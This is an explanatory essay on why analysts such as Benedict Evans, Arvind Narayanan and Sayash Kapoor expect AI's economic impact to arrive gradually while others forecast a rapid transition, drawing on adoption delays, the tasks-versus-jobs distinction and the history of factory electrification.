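# Moderate and rapid-transition views of AI's near-term impact, and why commentators move between them

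## What the two views claim and the terms they use

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and people who follow it closely disagree about how soon and how much it will change work and society. On the moderate view, AI matters about as much as the internet, smartphones or electricity did, and like them it will take many years to spread through the economy. On the rapid-transition view, AI will take over most cognitive work, or most AI research, within a few years, and social change will follow quickly. Well-informed people hold each view, and they mostly use the same AI models.

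Benedict Evans, an independent technology analyst and former partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, is a prominent moderate. In *A rational conversation on where AI is actually going*, a May 2026 interview in Lenny's Newsletter, he said AI was in its "1997", comparing it to the web's early and confusing stage that year. By contrast, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told the Financial Times that within 12 to 18 months AI would fully automate most tasks that involve sitting at a computer, including those in accounting, legal work, marketing and project management. Angelo (2026) reported the remarks in February in *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, so Suleyman's deadline is August 2027 at the latest.

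A follower of Evans and a follower of Suleyman can agree about what a model has done and still disagree about what happens next. For example, in December 2026 both might ask the same model to close a small company's monthly accounts. The model reconciles the ledger, queries two invoices and drafts a commentary for the directors. Evans's follower thinks the model is like an early website, with most of the useful products and habits still to come. Suleyman's follower expects the accounting profession to have little left to do by 2028.

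### Three questions inside one forecast

A forecast about "AI and accountants" combines several forecasts. One is about capability, meaning what a model can do when someone tests it, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Another is about how fast organisations adopt it. A company has to give the model access to its bank records, decide who signs the accounts, and satisfy its auditor. A third is about the effect on output and jobs, which depends on what the company does with the hours it saves. It might dismiss an accountant, or it might keep everyone and produce its cash forecast weekly instead of quarterly. The Irish Times' *Will artificial intelligence kill off the desk job?* (2026) raises the latter possibility for office work generally, suggesting that more output of some kinds could create more co-ordinating and deciding for people to do.

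Suleyman's forecast conflates capability with adoption. In Angelo's account, he reasoned from the growth in computing power to models with human-level performance on most professional tasks, and from there to AI having fully automated those tasks. Computing power is decent evidence about capability, but much weaker evidence about when a law firm will let a model send advice to clients without a lawyer reading it. It is much safer to claim that AI will be able to automate these tasks by 2028 than that it will have done so.

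An estimate from the consultancy McKinsey shows how much the later questions matter. In *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) calculated that roughly 11 million American workers in declining occupations may need to move to new jobs. Their range runs from six million to 16 million, depending on how fast employers adopt automation and how adoption affects the demand for labour. They treat what the machines could do in principle as a separate quantity, which they call automation potential.

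"AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, rests its whole case on this separation. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that a long causal chain runs from capability to social impact, and that benefits and harms arrive when people deploy AI, which may be long after a laboratory has developed it. They apply this even to AI that improves itself. If they are right, a person can expect very fast progress in capability and still hold a moderate view of adoption and jobs.

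Narayanan's own position in July 2026 came close to that combination. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) urged them to take recursive self-improvement seriously. This is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up the research further. But he also said that no milestone in a company's lab would suddenly put everyone out of work. He qualified his support for the normal-technology framework, calling it correct "unless and until" some discontinuity such as self-improvement arrives. He also expected the jobs of the future to be radically different from today's, so "moderate" here describes the pace and mechanism of change more than its final extent.

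The record of Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who holds the rapid-transition view, offers some evidence that a person can be right about one of these questions and wrong about the other. In 2021 he wrote an essay on what the world would look like in 2026. He later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI companies automate their own research during 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor judge his 2021 predictions about the technology eerily accurate, but his predictions about its social effects wrong overall, even in direction. This is only one forecaster, judged by his opponents. But Kokotajlo conceded the point about social effects in a podcast discussion with one of them, and he had less reason than they did to want it to be true.

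A believer in the rapid transition can accept all of this for present models and reject it for later ones. Kokotajlo does roughly that in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026). He expects that once AI research runs without people, the weaknesses of current systems, such as the huge amounts of data they need to learn, will disappear fairly quickly, leaving AI that learns flexibly from experience. Much of the slow work of adoption today consists of arranging a business around what the model cannot do. If those gaps closed, a good part of that work would no longer be needed, though audits and legal requirements would remain. The two camps therefore disagree mainly about whether a large enough jump in capability would also speed up adoption, and less about whether the two are different things.

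### The basic terms

A **general-purpose technology** is one that most industries use and that prompts further inventions in them. Electricity lit houses, but it also powered refrigerators, which changed how often families shopped for food. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson describes the moderate position as the view that AI belongs with electricity, the car and the internet, and that its effects will probably follow the patterns of earlier technologies. On the opposing view, as he describes it, cars changed the world, but no car ever redesigned itself into something else. Calling AI a general-purpose technology therefore doesn't settle the main dispute, because people who hold the rapid-transition view think AI is that and something more.

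**Diffusion** is the spread of a technology into regular use, including the changes in work and habit that make it worthwhile. Online dating is one example. In *AI Eats the World*, Evans (2025) charts the share of heterosexual American couples who met online, by the year they met, from 1995 to 2020, to show how the internet turned from a novelty into a basic part of daily life. Computers could already put strangers in touch in 1995, but it took much longer for large numbers of people to try online dating, tell their friends and stop being embarrassed.

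**AGI**, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across the range of cognitive work. Like a good new employee, it could learn the filing system in a week, calm an angry customer on the phone and plan the office move. Current models' abilities are far more uneven. Patel (2026) observes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that GPT-6, OpenAI's model family of late 2026, can solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous open questions in mathematics, but cannot do the job of his video editor. He nonetheless expects superintelligence, meaning AI better than people at essentially everything, by 2030, so not everyone who forecasts a rapid transition thinks today's models can already do office jobs.

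Forecasters who give different years for AGI may be predicting different events, because they define the term differently. One means AI that can do any job done remotely, another means AI that can conduct AI research by itself, and a third means the automation of all work, including physical work.

A **timeline** is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive. For example, at the start of 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected strong AGI in July 2031, but about a year later they expected it in November 2033 (Wiblin, 2026, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*).

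Forecasters usually give a timeline as a **median forecast**, the date by which they think arrival is as likely as not. A median doesn't show how late arrival could be. Two builders might both give Friday as their median for finishing a kitchen, even if one thinks a delay would last until Monday and the other thinks it could last until Christmas. Some people instead give a probability of arrival by a fixed date, which can also be used to work out where their median lies. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gives self-improving AI a 60% chance of arriving by 2028, Thompson reports. Since 60% is more than half, Clark's median can be no later than 2028.

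A forecaster with a late median date may still see a substantial chance of rapid change much sooner. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Patel that his median for full automation is 2040, but he also gives a probability of around 20% to an explosive feedback loop that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the probability of the same event above 50%. According to Patel, the two agreed that this difference is not huge and that either probability is high enough to require a serious plan.

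### Where the two views sit on a wider range

Evans describes himself as a centrist. In a podcast interview, The Knowledge Project's *Benedict Evans*, he calls AI the biggest thing since the iPhone but "only the biggest thing since the iPhone". He thinks comparisons to computing as a whole, electricity or the industrial revolution are too grand. His base case is a platform shift, in which the industry builds its new products around AI for 10 or 15 years and then moves on to something else. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are also moderates, do compare AI to electricity. Moderates differ a lot about the eventual size of the change, but they agree that it will come through products, firms and institutions, at a pace familiar from earlier technologies.

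People who expect a rapid transition also differ on timing. Kokotajlo thinks fully automated AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #195* in November that AI capable of all remote work might arrive within a year if trends continue, but that it might not. Erdil is hard to place in either camp because his median estimate is late, but his short-term odds are high enough to alarm most moderates. People on the rapid side also disagree about whether the result will be good. Some look forward to it, while Kokotajlo fears that companies will lose control of their systems unless they slow down substantially.

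The moderate view is often confused with a more skeptical one, that AI is largely useless. The technology analyst Ed Zitron holds the skeptical view, and IBTimes UK's *'GenAI Doesn't Work'* (2026) takes its title from his verdict. Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, finds a broader version of this story common among journalists and academics. In that version, progress has more or less stopped, AI makes nobody more productive, it costs more to supply than customers will pay, and the companies could go bankrupt at any time.

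This view differs from Evans's in kind, not just in degree of caution. Someone who ranks AI with the internet expects it to reshape industries and to make and destroy large companies. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their message is not "nothing to see here", and they point to effects that surprised most observers, such as the popularity of AI companions. A moderate would also predict heavy use by paying customers, which is a serious problem for the view that the product does not work.

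Wiblin's evidence against the "useless" view varies in quality. His own hours of daily use prove little, but his revenue figures are stronger. A group of forecasters who were optimistic about AI's abilities expected the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in 2025, and it reached about $30 billion. Costs also fell steeply. In late 2024 OpenAI spent $4,500 a question to pass a difficult reasoning test, and a year later it matched the result for $11 a question. These figures don't establish that AI raises output across an economy, but people would not have increased their spending almost fivefold in a year on something useless.

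Wiblin argues that AI companies make money on each additional paying customer, but he grants that they must still cover the cost of research, staff and training new models. Critics could be right that investors have overpaid even if the technology works, and moderates are comfortable with that combination. Thompson lists bubbles among the things that normal technologies produce, with the railways as a precedent, and Evans treats an AI bubble as a real possibility in his 2025 slides.

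### What AI could do by December 2026

Claims about AI's limits go out of date within months, but people keep repeating them. In February 2026 Angelo cited a study by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, in which AI tools made software developers about 20% slower. The developers used tools from early 2025. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) counts three jumps since then in the abilities of coding agents, which are models that write, run and correct software by themselves. His account starts with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025. The slowdown METR found was real, but it is no guide to how current tools affect developers' speed.

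Mathematics has moved at least as far. In November 2026 Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #196* that the proof exists in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that public models are improving rapidly at the skills AI research needs, and that those skills are getting harder to measure. AI also contributes to its own development. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (range 1.3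 to 3 times), probably mostly because of AI.

The models still lag at work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked them to design new tests of AI, a task close to its staff's daily work, and the staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

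## Benedict Evans's case that AI is another platform shift

Benedict Evans's case is mostly about the companies that buy technology. Very little of it depends on the work that models still do badly. He accepts that models are improving quickly and have already changed software development.

Evans began as a telecoms specialist in investment banking, then worked as an independent analyst of the mobile industry. He joined Andreessen Horowitz in 2014 and left in 2020, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with Benedict Evans About AI and Software* (2026), and now works independently in New York. Twice a year he produces a long slide presentation on the technology industry. In *Presentations*, he names Alphabet, L'Oréal, Swiss Re and Vodafone among the companies he has presented to. He asks the questions their executives would ask, such as what a competitor could do with AI and whether AI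 breaks something the business relies on.

Evans calls AI "only the biggest thing since the iPhone". He told The Knowledge Project that he expects AI to affect employment and productivity much as earlier platform shifts did, and that in ten years it will "just be software". In his May 2026 interview with Lenny's Newsletter, he compared AI to the internet or mobile and again said it was no bigger. He says the internet and smartphones were a big deal, and that AI will change nearly everything too. He sees no point in arguing about whether it is 20% or 100% bigger than the internet.

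Evans compares the present to 1997 because people then would have predicted the internet's effects badly. A sensible person would have said that the internet had nothing to do with driving a taxi, except perhaps booking, yet Uber later upended the trade. Nobody would have picked Apple, then a declining computer maker, as the big winner. Evans's May 2026 slides also list things that once seemed important and then faded, including web portals, the WAP standard for browsing on early mobile phones, and Nokia. For the same reason, he dismisses studies that score each occupation by its "exposure" to AI. He thinks it is absurd to say that software could automate 17% of a senior law partner's work, and he expects some of the biggest changes to come in trades that nobody thought were exposed.

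### What happens in a platform shift

Evans counts mainframes, personal computers, the web and smartphones as four earlier platform shifts. In each, investment, new companies and most innovation moved to the new kind of computing. The old leader could lose its position even if it kept its product. Microsoft's software ran on almost every computer sold in the PC era, but its share collapses on Evans's chart once smartphones are included.

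Outside the technology industry, the effects vary much more. Evans contrasts New York's taxis, which lost much of their trade to Uber and its rivals, with American hotels, which have lost only a little to Airbnb. His view therefore allows that AI could ruin a particular industry, but he doubts that anyone can say in advance which one.

He also thinks people typically start by using a new technology to do old things better, then find things that only it makes possible, and sometimes change the question altogether. In recorded music, for example, downloads let listeners get an album without buying a disc, but streaming companies then asked what people would pay for access to all the music there is.

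New platforms are often bad at the old job at first. In an early 2025 passage that Willison quotes, Evans says that demanding precise information retrieval from a language model may be like asking whether an Apple II, a home computer of the late 1970s, could stay running as reliably as a mainframe. It couldn't, and for a long time banks didn't run on home computers, but people bought them for other things. The comparison gives Evans an answer to skeptics who list AI's errors, but it also means he can't use those errors as evidence that AI's impact will stay small.

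### Why a good model does not quickly change a company

In *AI and the automation of work*, a July 2023 essay, Evans forecast that AI's effects in the workplace would take "years, not weeks". A typical large company already had more than 400 separate software applications but had moved barely a quarter of its workflows to the cloud. A law firm that wanted to use a translation model also needed security, version control and protection for client privilege, so somebody had to build a legal product around the model, and the firm had to decide to buy it. Evans observed that many customers of software startups take 18 months to make a decision, which is as long as the startups' funding cycles.

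By 2026 coding agents could build a simple tool in minutes, which seems to remove at least one of these delays. In his September essay *AI, tools and transformation*, Evans (2026) responds to people who conclude that everyone will now make their own software, or just have the model do the task. He thinks they are generalising from Silicon Valley, where everybody builds tools for a living. A great matrimonial lawyer spends the day thinking about clients and cases and doesn't wonder what better software for legal discovery would do. An hour of repetitive work can go unquestioned for years because the person doing it thinks of it as part of the job.

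Even people who do build tools often don't see the problem. Evans says that many successful software companies came after half a dozen failed attempts that had picked the wrong approach or problem. He might have given more weight to the fact that cheaper code makes each attempt cheaper. Someone who can try ten ideas in a month should find the right one sooner, although someone still has to recognise it.

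Changing how a company works also requires other people to agree. Suppose a clerk at a manufacturer finds that a model can match suppliers' invoices to purchase orders and flag the odd ones. She can start doing this at her own desk tomorrow, but she can't change how the company pays its bills on her own. Evans estimates that a process like that may involve 50 or 500 people in five departments, with three main record systems and four sets of regulations, and she has no authority over any of them. The company has to approve the change and make a purchase, and Evans puts the sales process at 18 months.

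Evans thinks some useful work gets done without such purchases. A small firm that hires five graduates a year can track them with email and a shared spreadsheet. PwC, which hires 3,000 to 4,000, needs everyone to follow the same steps and somebody to answer for mistakes, so it pays for dedicated software. As a task becomes frequent and risky, companies move it from improvised tools to formal ones with audit, security and maintenance. Evans expects AI to improve existing applications and produce many new specialised ones, so he forecasts more software, while others expect the model to replace it.

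The AI companies' own behaviour gives Evans some support. In the May interview, his host remarked that the most advanced labs were investing the most in consulting services and in engineers who work inside customers' businesses. Evans said this was because a company that wants to rethink its workflows needs five or ten people for a month or two just to work out what to automate, and few companies have those people sitting idle. If the models could already reorganise a business without help, the labs would have much less reason to pay for this work. This is good evidence that businesses still needed the help in mid-2026, but it doesn't show how long they will need it.

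### Why he expects applications to make the money

Evans also doubts that the companies making the models will keep most of the profit, a view he called a "provisional thesis" in May 2026. He argues that models so far look like commodities and have no network effects, meaning that a model doesn't become more valuable to each user as more people use it. In his view, a chat box is a poor way to do most work, so people need applications, and no lab can build all of them. The models would then become infrastructure, and other companies would build the valuable products on top.

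As evidence, he uses a chart of benchmark scores that shows the leading labs close together. When Google's Gemini 3 topped the rankings in November 2025, Evans (2025) wrote in his newsletter that he struggled to get excited because the lead would change again in a month or two. He was more interested in how ordinary users were giving Google's new image generator videos or slides and getting detailed diagrams back.

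Evans draws a comparison with mobile networks, the industry he used to work in. They carry well over a thousand times as much data as in 2010 and take in about a trillion dollars a year, but their share prices are roughly flat because other companies make the apps and services people use on their phones. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he expected to sell intelligence on a meter like electricity or water, Evans replied that Altman evidently needed someone to explain utility margins to him. An electricity company gets no share of the price of a washing machine. In *Is AI Really Eating the World?*, a commentary on the November 2025 deck, Dubach names proprietary data, customer relationships and distribution as advantages that may last longer than access to a leading model.

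Evans accepts that the labs can charge high prices for now, since demand far exceeds supply. Whether that lasts may depend on whether AI progress levels off or accelerates, which the two camps disagree about. Ev Randle, a partner at the venture firm Benchmark, argued on a June 2026 podcast that labs will be in a frightening position if progress reaches a ceiling and open models get to 95% of what the best closed ones can do. But he expects a lab that achieves recursive self-improvement to have great pricing power. So an investor who relies on the commodity thesis is also betting against one lab pulling far ahead. 董静 (Dong Jing) reported Randle's comments for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn in *颠覆VC常识！Benchmark合伙人：AI时代的投资估值新模式*.

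Even if Evans is right about profits, that implies only that the labs' investors may be disappointed. Electricity is a low-margin commodity, and it transformed nearly every industry. Evans uses electricity to explain why AI companies may earn little, and elsewhere he says the comparison overstates AI's overall importance. Both claims could be true, but low profits wouldn't be evidence that AI is less important than electricity.

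### Tasks and jobs

When executives ask which jobs AI will remove, Evans asks them to separate the task from the job. The task is what a person visibly produces, such as a slide deck, a spreadsheet or code. The job is what the employer or client is paying for, which often includes judgement, taste and knowledge that nobody has written down. Evans says a company that hires McKinsey receives 75 slides, but it has paid for people to walk around the business, learn its internal politics and work out why it hadn't already fixed the problem.

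For some workers, the automated task is the whole job. The United States once employed tens of thousands of elevator attendants. In 1950 Otis launched the Autotronic, an automatic elevator, and over the following decades the occupation disappeared. As Evans puts it, the entire job became a button. Once passengers could reach the right floor by themselves, there was nothing left to pay an attendant for.

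Accountants had the opposite experience. Their share of American employment rose through most of the twentieth century, even as adding machines, mainframes and spreadsheets took over the arithmetic. Evans explains this partly with the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because people would find more uses for cheap steam power. Similarly, by the 1880s one clerk with a typewriter and carbon paper could produce more than ten times as much as a copyist with a pen, and employers hired far more clerks.

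This explanation depends on how much demand grows. If a machine lets one accountant do the work of ten, the number of accountants stays the same only when customers want ten times as much accounting. If they want five times as much, half the accountants have to go, and if they want twenty times as much, the profession doubles. The outcome depends on how much useful accounting people were going without because it cost too much, which the technology doesn't determine. People were evidently going without a great deal of accounting, but elevator passengers had no use for ten times as many rides.

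Supermarket barcodes, which arrived in 1974, had their biggest effect on the range of products shops carried. A shop that counted stock by hand could manage only so many products, and Evans credits automated inventory management with letting American supermarkets stock about five times as many. Someone forecasting the barcode's impact by studying stock clerks would have missed this effect.

Evans also asks owners whether the cost of a task was protecting their business. Newspapers and record companies faced little competition partly because printing presses and CD distribution were expensive. The internet removed that cost, and many of them suffered even though people wanted news and music as much as ever. Evans expects AI to do the same to industries that are safe today because they involve a lot of boring work. Even a good journalist could lose a job that nobody had automated because the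 newspaper was failing.

These examples show that several outcomes are possible, but they are weaker evidence of how common each one is, because Evans chose them. The rise in accountants also had causes other than software, as he says himself about a related chart of graduate hiring. A bigger problem is that it is much easier to tell a task from a job in hindsight. On another slide, Evans asks whether the Philippines' large outsourcing industry will turn out to be a task or a job, and leaves the question open.

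The accountants' history also depends on a condition that Evans stated in 2023, that the machine multiplied what a person could do but the employer still needed the person. At the small company whose model closes its monthly accounts, the accountant is in the same position as her predecessors who got spreadsheets if she now spends her days advising the directors on cash and prices. But if the model also provides that advice and the directors trust it, more demand for advice will increase use of the model without giving her more work.

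### How his emphasis moved between 2023 and 2026

Evans's 2023 presentation, *AI and Everything Else*, consisted largely of basic questions. In *AI, and everything else*, a reader's note published that December, Werdmuller (2023) mentions several of them, including what the technology is and whether OpenAI would become a gatekeeper. Werdmuller also found it useful that Evans compared the excitement about AI with the earlier excitement about cryptocurrency, since the two looked very different.

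Evans published the first deck called *AI eats the world* on 14 November 2024 and used the title for the next three. A Hacker News reader, topherjaynes (2026), compared all four in *AI eats the world (Spring 26)*. On this reading, Evans argued in November 2024 that AI might be the next platform shift, but that its usefulness and business model were still unsettled. By May 2025 he saw signs that models were becoming commodities and had turned to products, errors and adoption by companies. That month, on The MAD Podcast, he asked "What do you mean better?" while complaining about people who dismiss what models can't do by saying they are getting better all the time.

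Evans's November 2025 presentation focused on money, covering the rush to build data centres, the shortage of electrical power and the possibility of a bubble. *Benedict Evans's (former a16z partner) Autumn update on AI* (2025), a summary by a member of the investment body CFA UK, lists an "unknown ceiling" among the presentation's main points. Nobody knows how good AI models can get, whereas analysts of earlier platforms had a fair idea of the technology's limits. This is an important concession for someone arguing from precedent. In a December interview with Erik Torenberg of Andreessen Horowitz, Evans discussed what would have to happen for AI to become more transformative than the internet.

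The May 2026 deck was the most definite. In it, Evans put forward the commodity thesis and treated software development as already transformed. In the interview that month, he said that all of a big company's software might look radically different in three to ten years, with the change coming sector by sector. The lower end of that range is mid-2029, which a rapid-transition forecaster would consider late but hardly slow.

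He presented his next deck, *AI Questions*, in November 2026 at Slush, a startup conference in Helsinki. The new title drops a phrase he had used for two years, and it fits what he wrote under his own thesis in May, that these might be the wrong answers but were hopefully the right questions. The title doesn't show whether he changed his forecast. His September essay was as moderate about companies as anything he had written before.

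Up to that essay, he had moved neither towards the rapid-transition view nor away from it. He became surer that AI is a platform shift and more specific about who would profit. He also went from comparing AI to the iPhone to comparing it to the internet, a slightly larger comparison, though he classes both as platform shifts and may mean nothing by the change. His view of the pace stayed the same. In 2023, and again in May and September 2026, he said a large company takes 18 months to buy software, while over that period the models went from drafting emails to building working programs. The figure may not have changed because it describes committees and budgets, which better models don't directly affect. It would still be worth checking, since he was using it before anyone could have seen how AI affects it.

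### Does "no one knows" rule anything out?

On a May 2026 slide, Evans says that the answer to every question about AI is either "No-one knows" or another question, what happened the last time everything changed. Someone who only ever gave those two answers would be hard to prove wrong. Evans can cite the pattern of past changes if AI spreads slowly, or his advice to presume radical uncertainty if something astonishing happens.

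Budd (2026), in *What Designers Should Take From Benedict Evans’ Latest AI Deck*, defends the decks as a set of lenses for seeing where money is going and which comparisons are lazy, rather than as simplistic predictions. That reasonably describes how a designer or executive might use them. It doesn't cover Evans's remarks about AI's overall size, because "only as big as the internet" is a prediction by any ordinary standard.

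Several of Evans's public claims could turn out to be wrong within a few years. The commodity thesis would fail if one lab kept a large lead and high margins after the shortage of computing power had ended. His account of how companies change would be doubtful if large firms regularly replaced their core systems in a few months. The effect on jobs would no longer resemble that of the web or the smartphone if office employment fell steeply across many occupations at once and did not recover. Any of these outcomes would be strong evidence against his case.

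If nobody knows how far the technology can go, Evans doesn't know that AI will be "only" as big as the internet. He does call this his base case, which is reasonable, because someone with no special information about a new platform should start from what the previous ones did. But a base case could have a 60% or a 95% chance of being right, and he doesn't say which. Ege Erdil, for example, combines a late median date with a substantial chance of an explosive feedback loop this decade. Evans's slides are consistent with nearly the same view, but also with putting that chance at 1%. The difference would matter a lot to a government deciding whether to prepare for the explosive case.

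### Can earlier shifts guide us if AI does the adapting?

Four cases is a small sample, and in all of them people had to work out how to use the new technology, which may be less true of AI. People took many years to work out what a personal computer could do for an accounts department, for example. Most of the delays Evans describes came from the time people took to notice uses, build what was needed and agree to changes. A model that could do much of the noticing and building would shorten those delays, but past shifts would be little guide to how much.

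Evans has answered parts of this objection. When people said in 2023 that AI would spread faster than earlier tools because it was more general, he replied that Excel is general-purpose too. A law partner drafting a paper and an insurance employee challenging a claim need different controls, whichever model they use. In his 2026 deck, he also warns all 25-year-olds that each previous platform looked totally different at the time. That is a useful check on enthusiasm, but it doesn't show whether AI really is different.

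He went furthest in two discussions of AGI. In the 2023 essay he conceded that a machine able to do everything a person does would break his pattern, because a company might need only the machine, rather than one accountant with Excel doing the work of ten. He then called the argument circular, because it assumes a machine without limits and concludes that the machine has no limits. This objection works against people who treat AGI as certain by definition, but not against someone who argues from measured progress and gives AGI a probability.

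Evans gives a fuller reply in his May 2024 essay *Ways to think about AGI*. He points out that there is no theory of what general intelligence is or why language models work as well as they do. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Experts now disagree, and Evans says that averaging their guesses would not produce knowledge, just as surveying theologians would not settle the nature of God. He contrasts AI research with the Apollo programme, whose engineers knew how far away the moon was and how much thrust the rocket needed. He says AI researchers can see their models improving but don't know how far they are from general intelligence.

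This is his best argument, but it also counts against him, because someone who doesn't know how far away the moon is has no grounds for assuming that it is far. Evans partly admits this. Asked whether the models will get there, he answers "Maybe, yes!", and after saying that AI will by default become just more software, he calls that "the answer I prefer myself". He also wrote that nobody could plot people and ChatGPT on one chart to see when the lines would meet. METR has since made a partial version, which measures models by how long the tasks they can complete take skilled humans. It covers mostly software work, so it doesn't show how far away AGI is, but it gives forecasters more evidence than they had in 2024.

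Evans's September 2026 essay is the most relevant to the narrower question of self-adaptation, because in it he imagines a model that makes tools on request or simply does the task. He replies that most people won't think to ask, which is convincing for a model that waits for instructions but less so for one with access to a company's email, calls and records. In his slides from May, he suggests that a model could listen to a million customer calls a day and report patterns in them, or identify which pricing changes would keep more customers. A model that did this well would find problems the staff had missed, which he describes as the hard part.

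People would still need to agree to changes. A model can propose a better way to pay suppliers, but the finance director still has to approve it and the auditor still has to accept it. Evans's argument is therefore strong for established companies. It is weaker for new companies, which have no old system to replace and no departments to persuade. Uber changed the taxi trade by competing with taxi firms rather than waiting 18 months for them to decide to buy its software. A new accountancy firm that used models for nearly everything could try the same, though it would still have to win clients and satisfy regulators.

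## Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that adoption sets the pace

Evans bases his account of slow adoption mostly on how large companies buy software. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a more general theory that also covers hospitals, courts and governments. They first published it in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute.

The essay predicts that AI will transform the economy and society over decades, and it recommends treating AI as a tool that people can and should control. Narayanan and Kapoor call the prediction their median outcome but give no probabilities. They expect AI to become far more advanced, but they think people and organisations will stay in charge of it and that controlling it will take up a growing share of people's work.

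### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

In their terms, invention is the development of new methods, such as language models, and innovation is the development of products that use them. People then have to adopt the products and, finally, reorganize their work around them. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example of each stage, a way to measure it and some reasons it can't go faster.

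| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Unreliable models, and the last stretch of product work |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Time to learn, and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Reorganising firms, and changing laws and norms |

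A language model can pass the bar exam, but Narayanan points out that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. A product for lawyers must find real precedents every time and never invent one. Hospitals had similar trouble with software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Prospect magazine, Narayanan and Kapoor have studied such systems and found that they often fail in real use.

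Self-driving cars took decades, partly because so many unusual situations turn up only on real roads. Narayanan thinks language models are now in a similar position. They have learned what they can from the internet and must learn from real use, so slow adoption also slows product improvement. This argument is weaker for mathematics and much of programming, where a computer can check the answers and a model can practise without customers.

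Learning to use a tool is slow but fairly predictable, while changes that require many people to act together may not happen at all. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising it have become obvious.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish diffusion from deployment, which only makes a capability available. OpenAI can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people almost instantly. But nearly a year after OpenAI first added "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. They accept that instant deployment makes adoption feel faster. In the 1990s a family could put off deciding about the internet until computers got cheaper. Now anyone who hears about a new use for AI can try it the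 same evening, and has to decide whether to do so.

### Why factories took decades to use electricity

Their main historical example is the electrification of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts under the ceilings, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Owners arranged the machines around the shafts, often on several floors, so the power didn't have to travel far.

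Engineers had working dynamos in the 1870s, and Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882. Many factory owners then replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. These early attempts brought little advantage, according to a discussion of the four stages published by O'Reilly. In 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories.

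The large gains came after owners gave each machine its own small motor. They no longer needed the shafts, so they could arrange machines in the order of the work, on a single floor and under a lighter roof. They could also stop one machine without stopping the rest. But they had to put up new buildings, redesign the flow of work and retrain workers. The economic historian Paul David studied this delay in a 1990 paper. *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, an essay on AI's economic effects, cites his finding that factories took nearly half a century to reorganise around the dynamo. American manufacturing productivity rose sharply only in the 1920s.

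Steam was also slow to bring gains. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that they came only after 1830, because the industries that used steam were at first a small part of the economy (cited in IMF, 2025). An industry that accounts for 2% of output can double its production and still add only 2% to the total. So even if AI has already transformed programming, national figures may show little of it for some time.

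These examples are good evidence that a useful invention can take decades to raise output, but they don't show that AI will take as long. A factory owner in 1900 had a reason to wait, because the old building still worked and a new one was expensive. An accounts department has old record systems and approval rules, which Evans describes, but a company can replace those without putting up a new building.

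The dynamo may also be the wrong comparison. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) ask whether generative AI is more like the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth only until everyone had one. They call AI's effect on the process of innovation a crucial open question. AI already helps researchers build AI, while electric motors gave engineers little help in designing better motors.

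### Limits that a better model doesn't remove

Recursive self-improvement would speed up invention, and probably some product development. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of the limits on later stages would remain because they lie outside the AI system. A doctor who relies on a chatbot's diagnosis is still liable for malpractice, and a regulator still has to approve a medical device. An experiment on patients still has to wait for them to respond, no matter how good the model that designed it is.

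Suppose a new drug takes ten years, two to find the molecule and eight to test it in people. If AI cut the search to a day, the drug would still take eight years, and making the model a thousand times faster after that would save less than a day. To save more time, AI would have to shorten the trials, perhaps by picking drugs that fail less often or by simulating some of the tests, and the regulator would have to accept the results.

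Narayanan and Kapoor also find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that weren't slowing it down, because earlier software had already made them fast. In law and scientific research, they think competition can cancel the gains. If two opposing law firms can each draft motions in half the time, they may both file twice as many, so the case ends no sooner.

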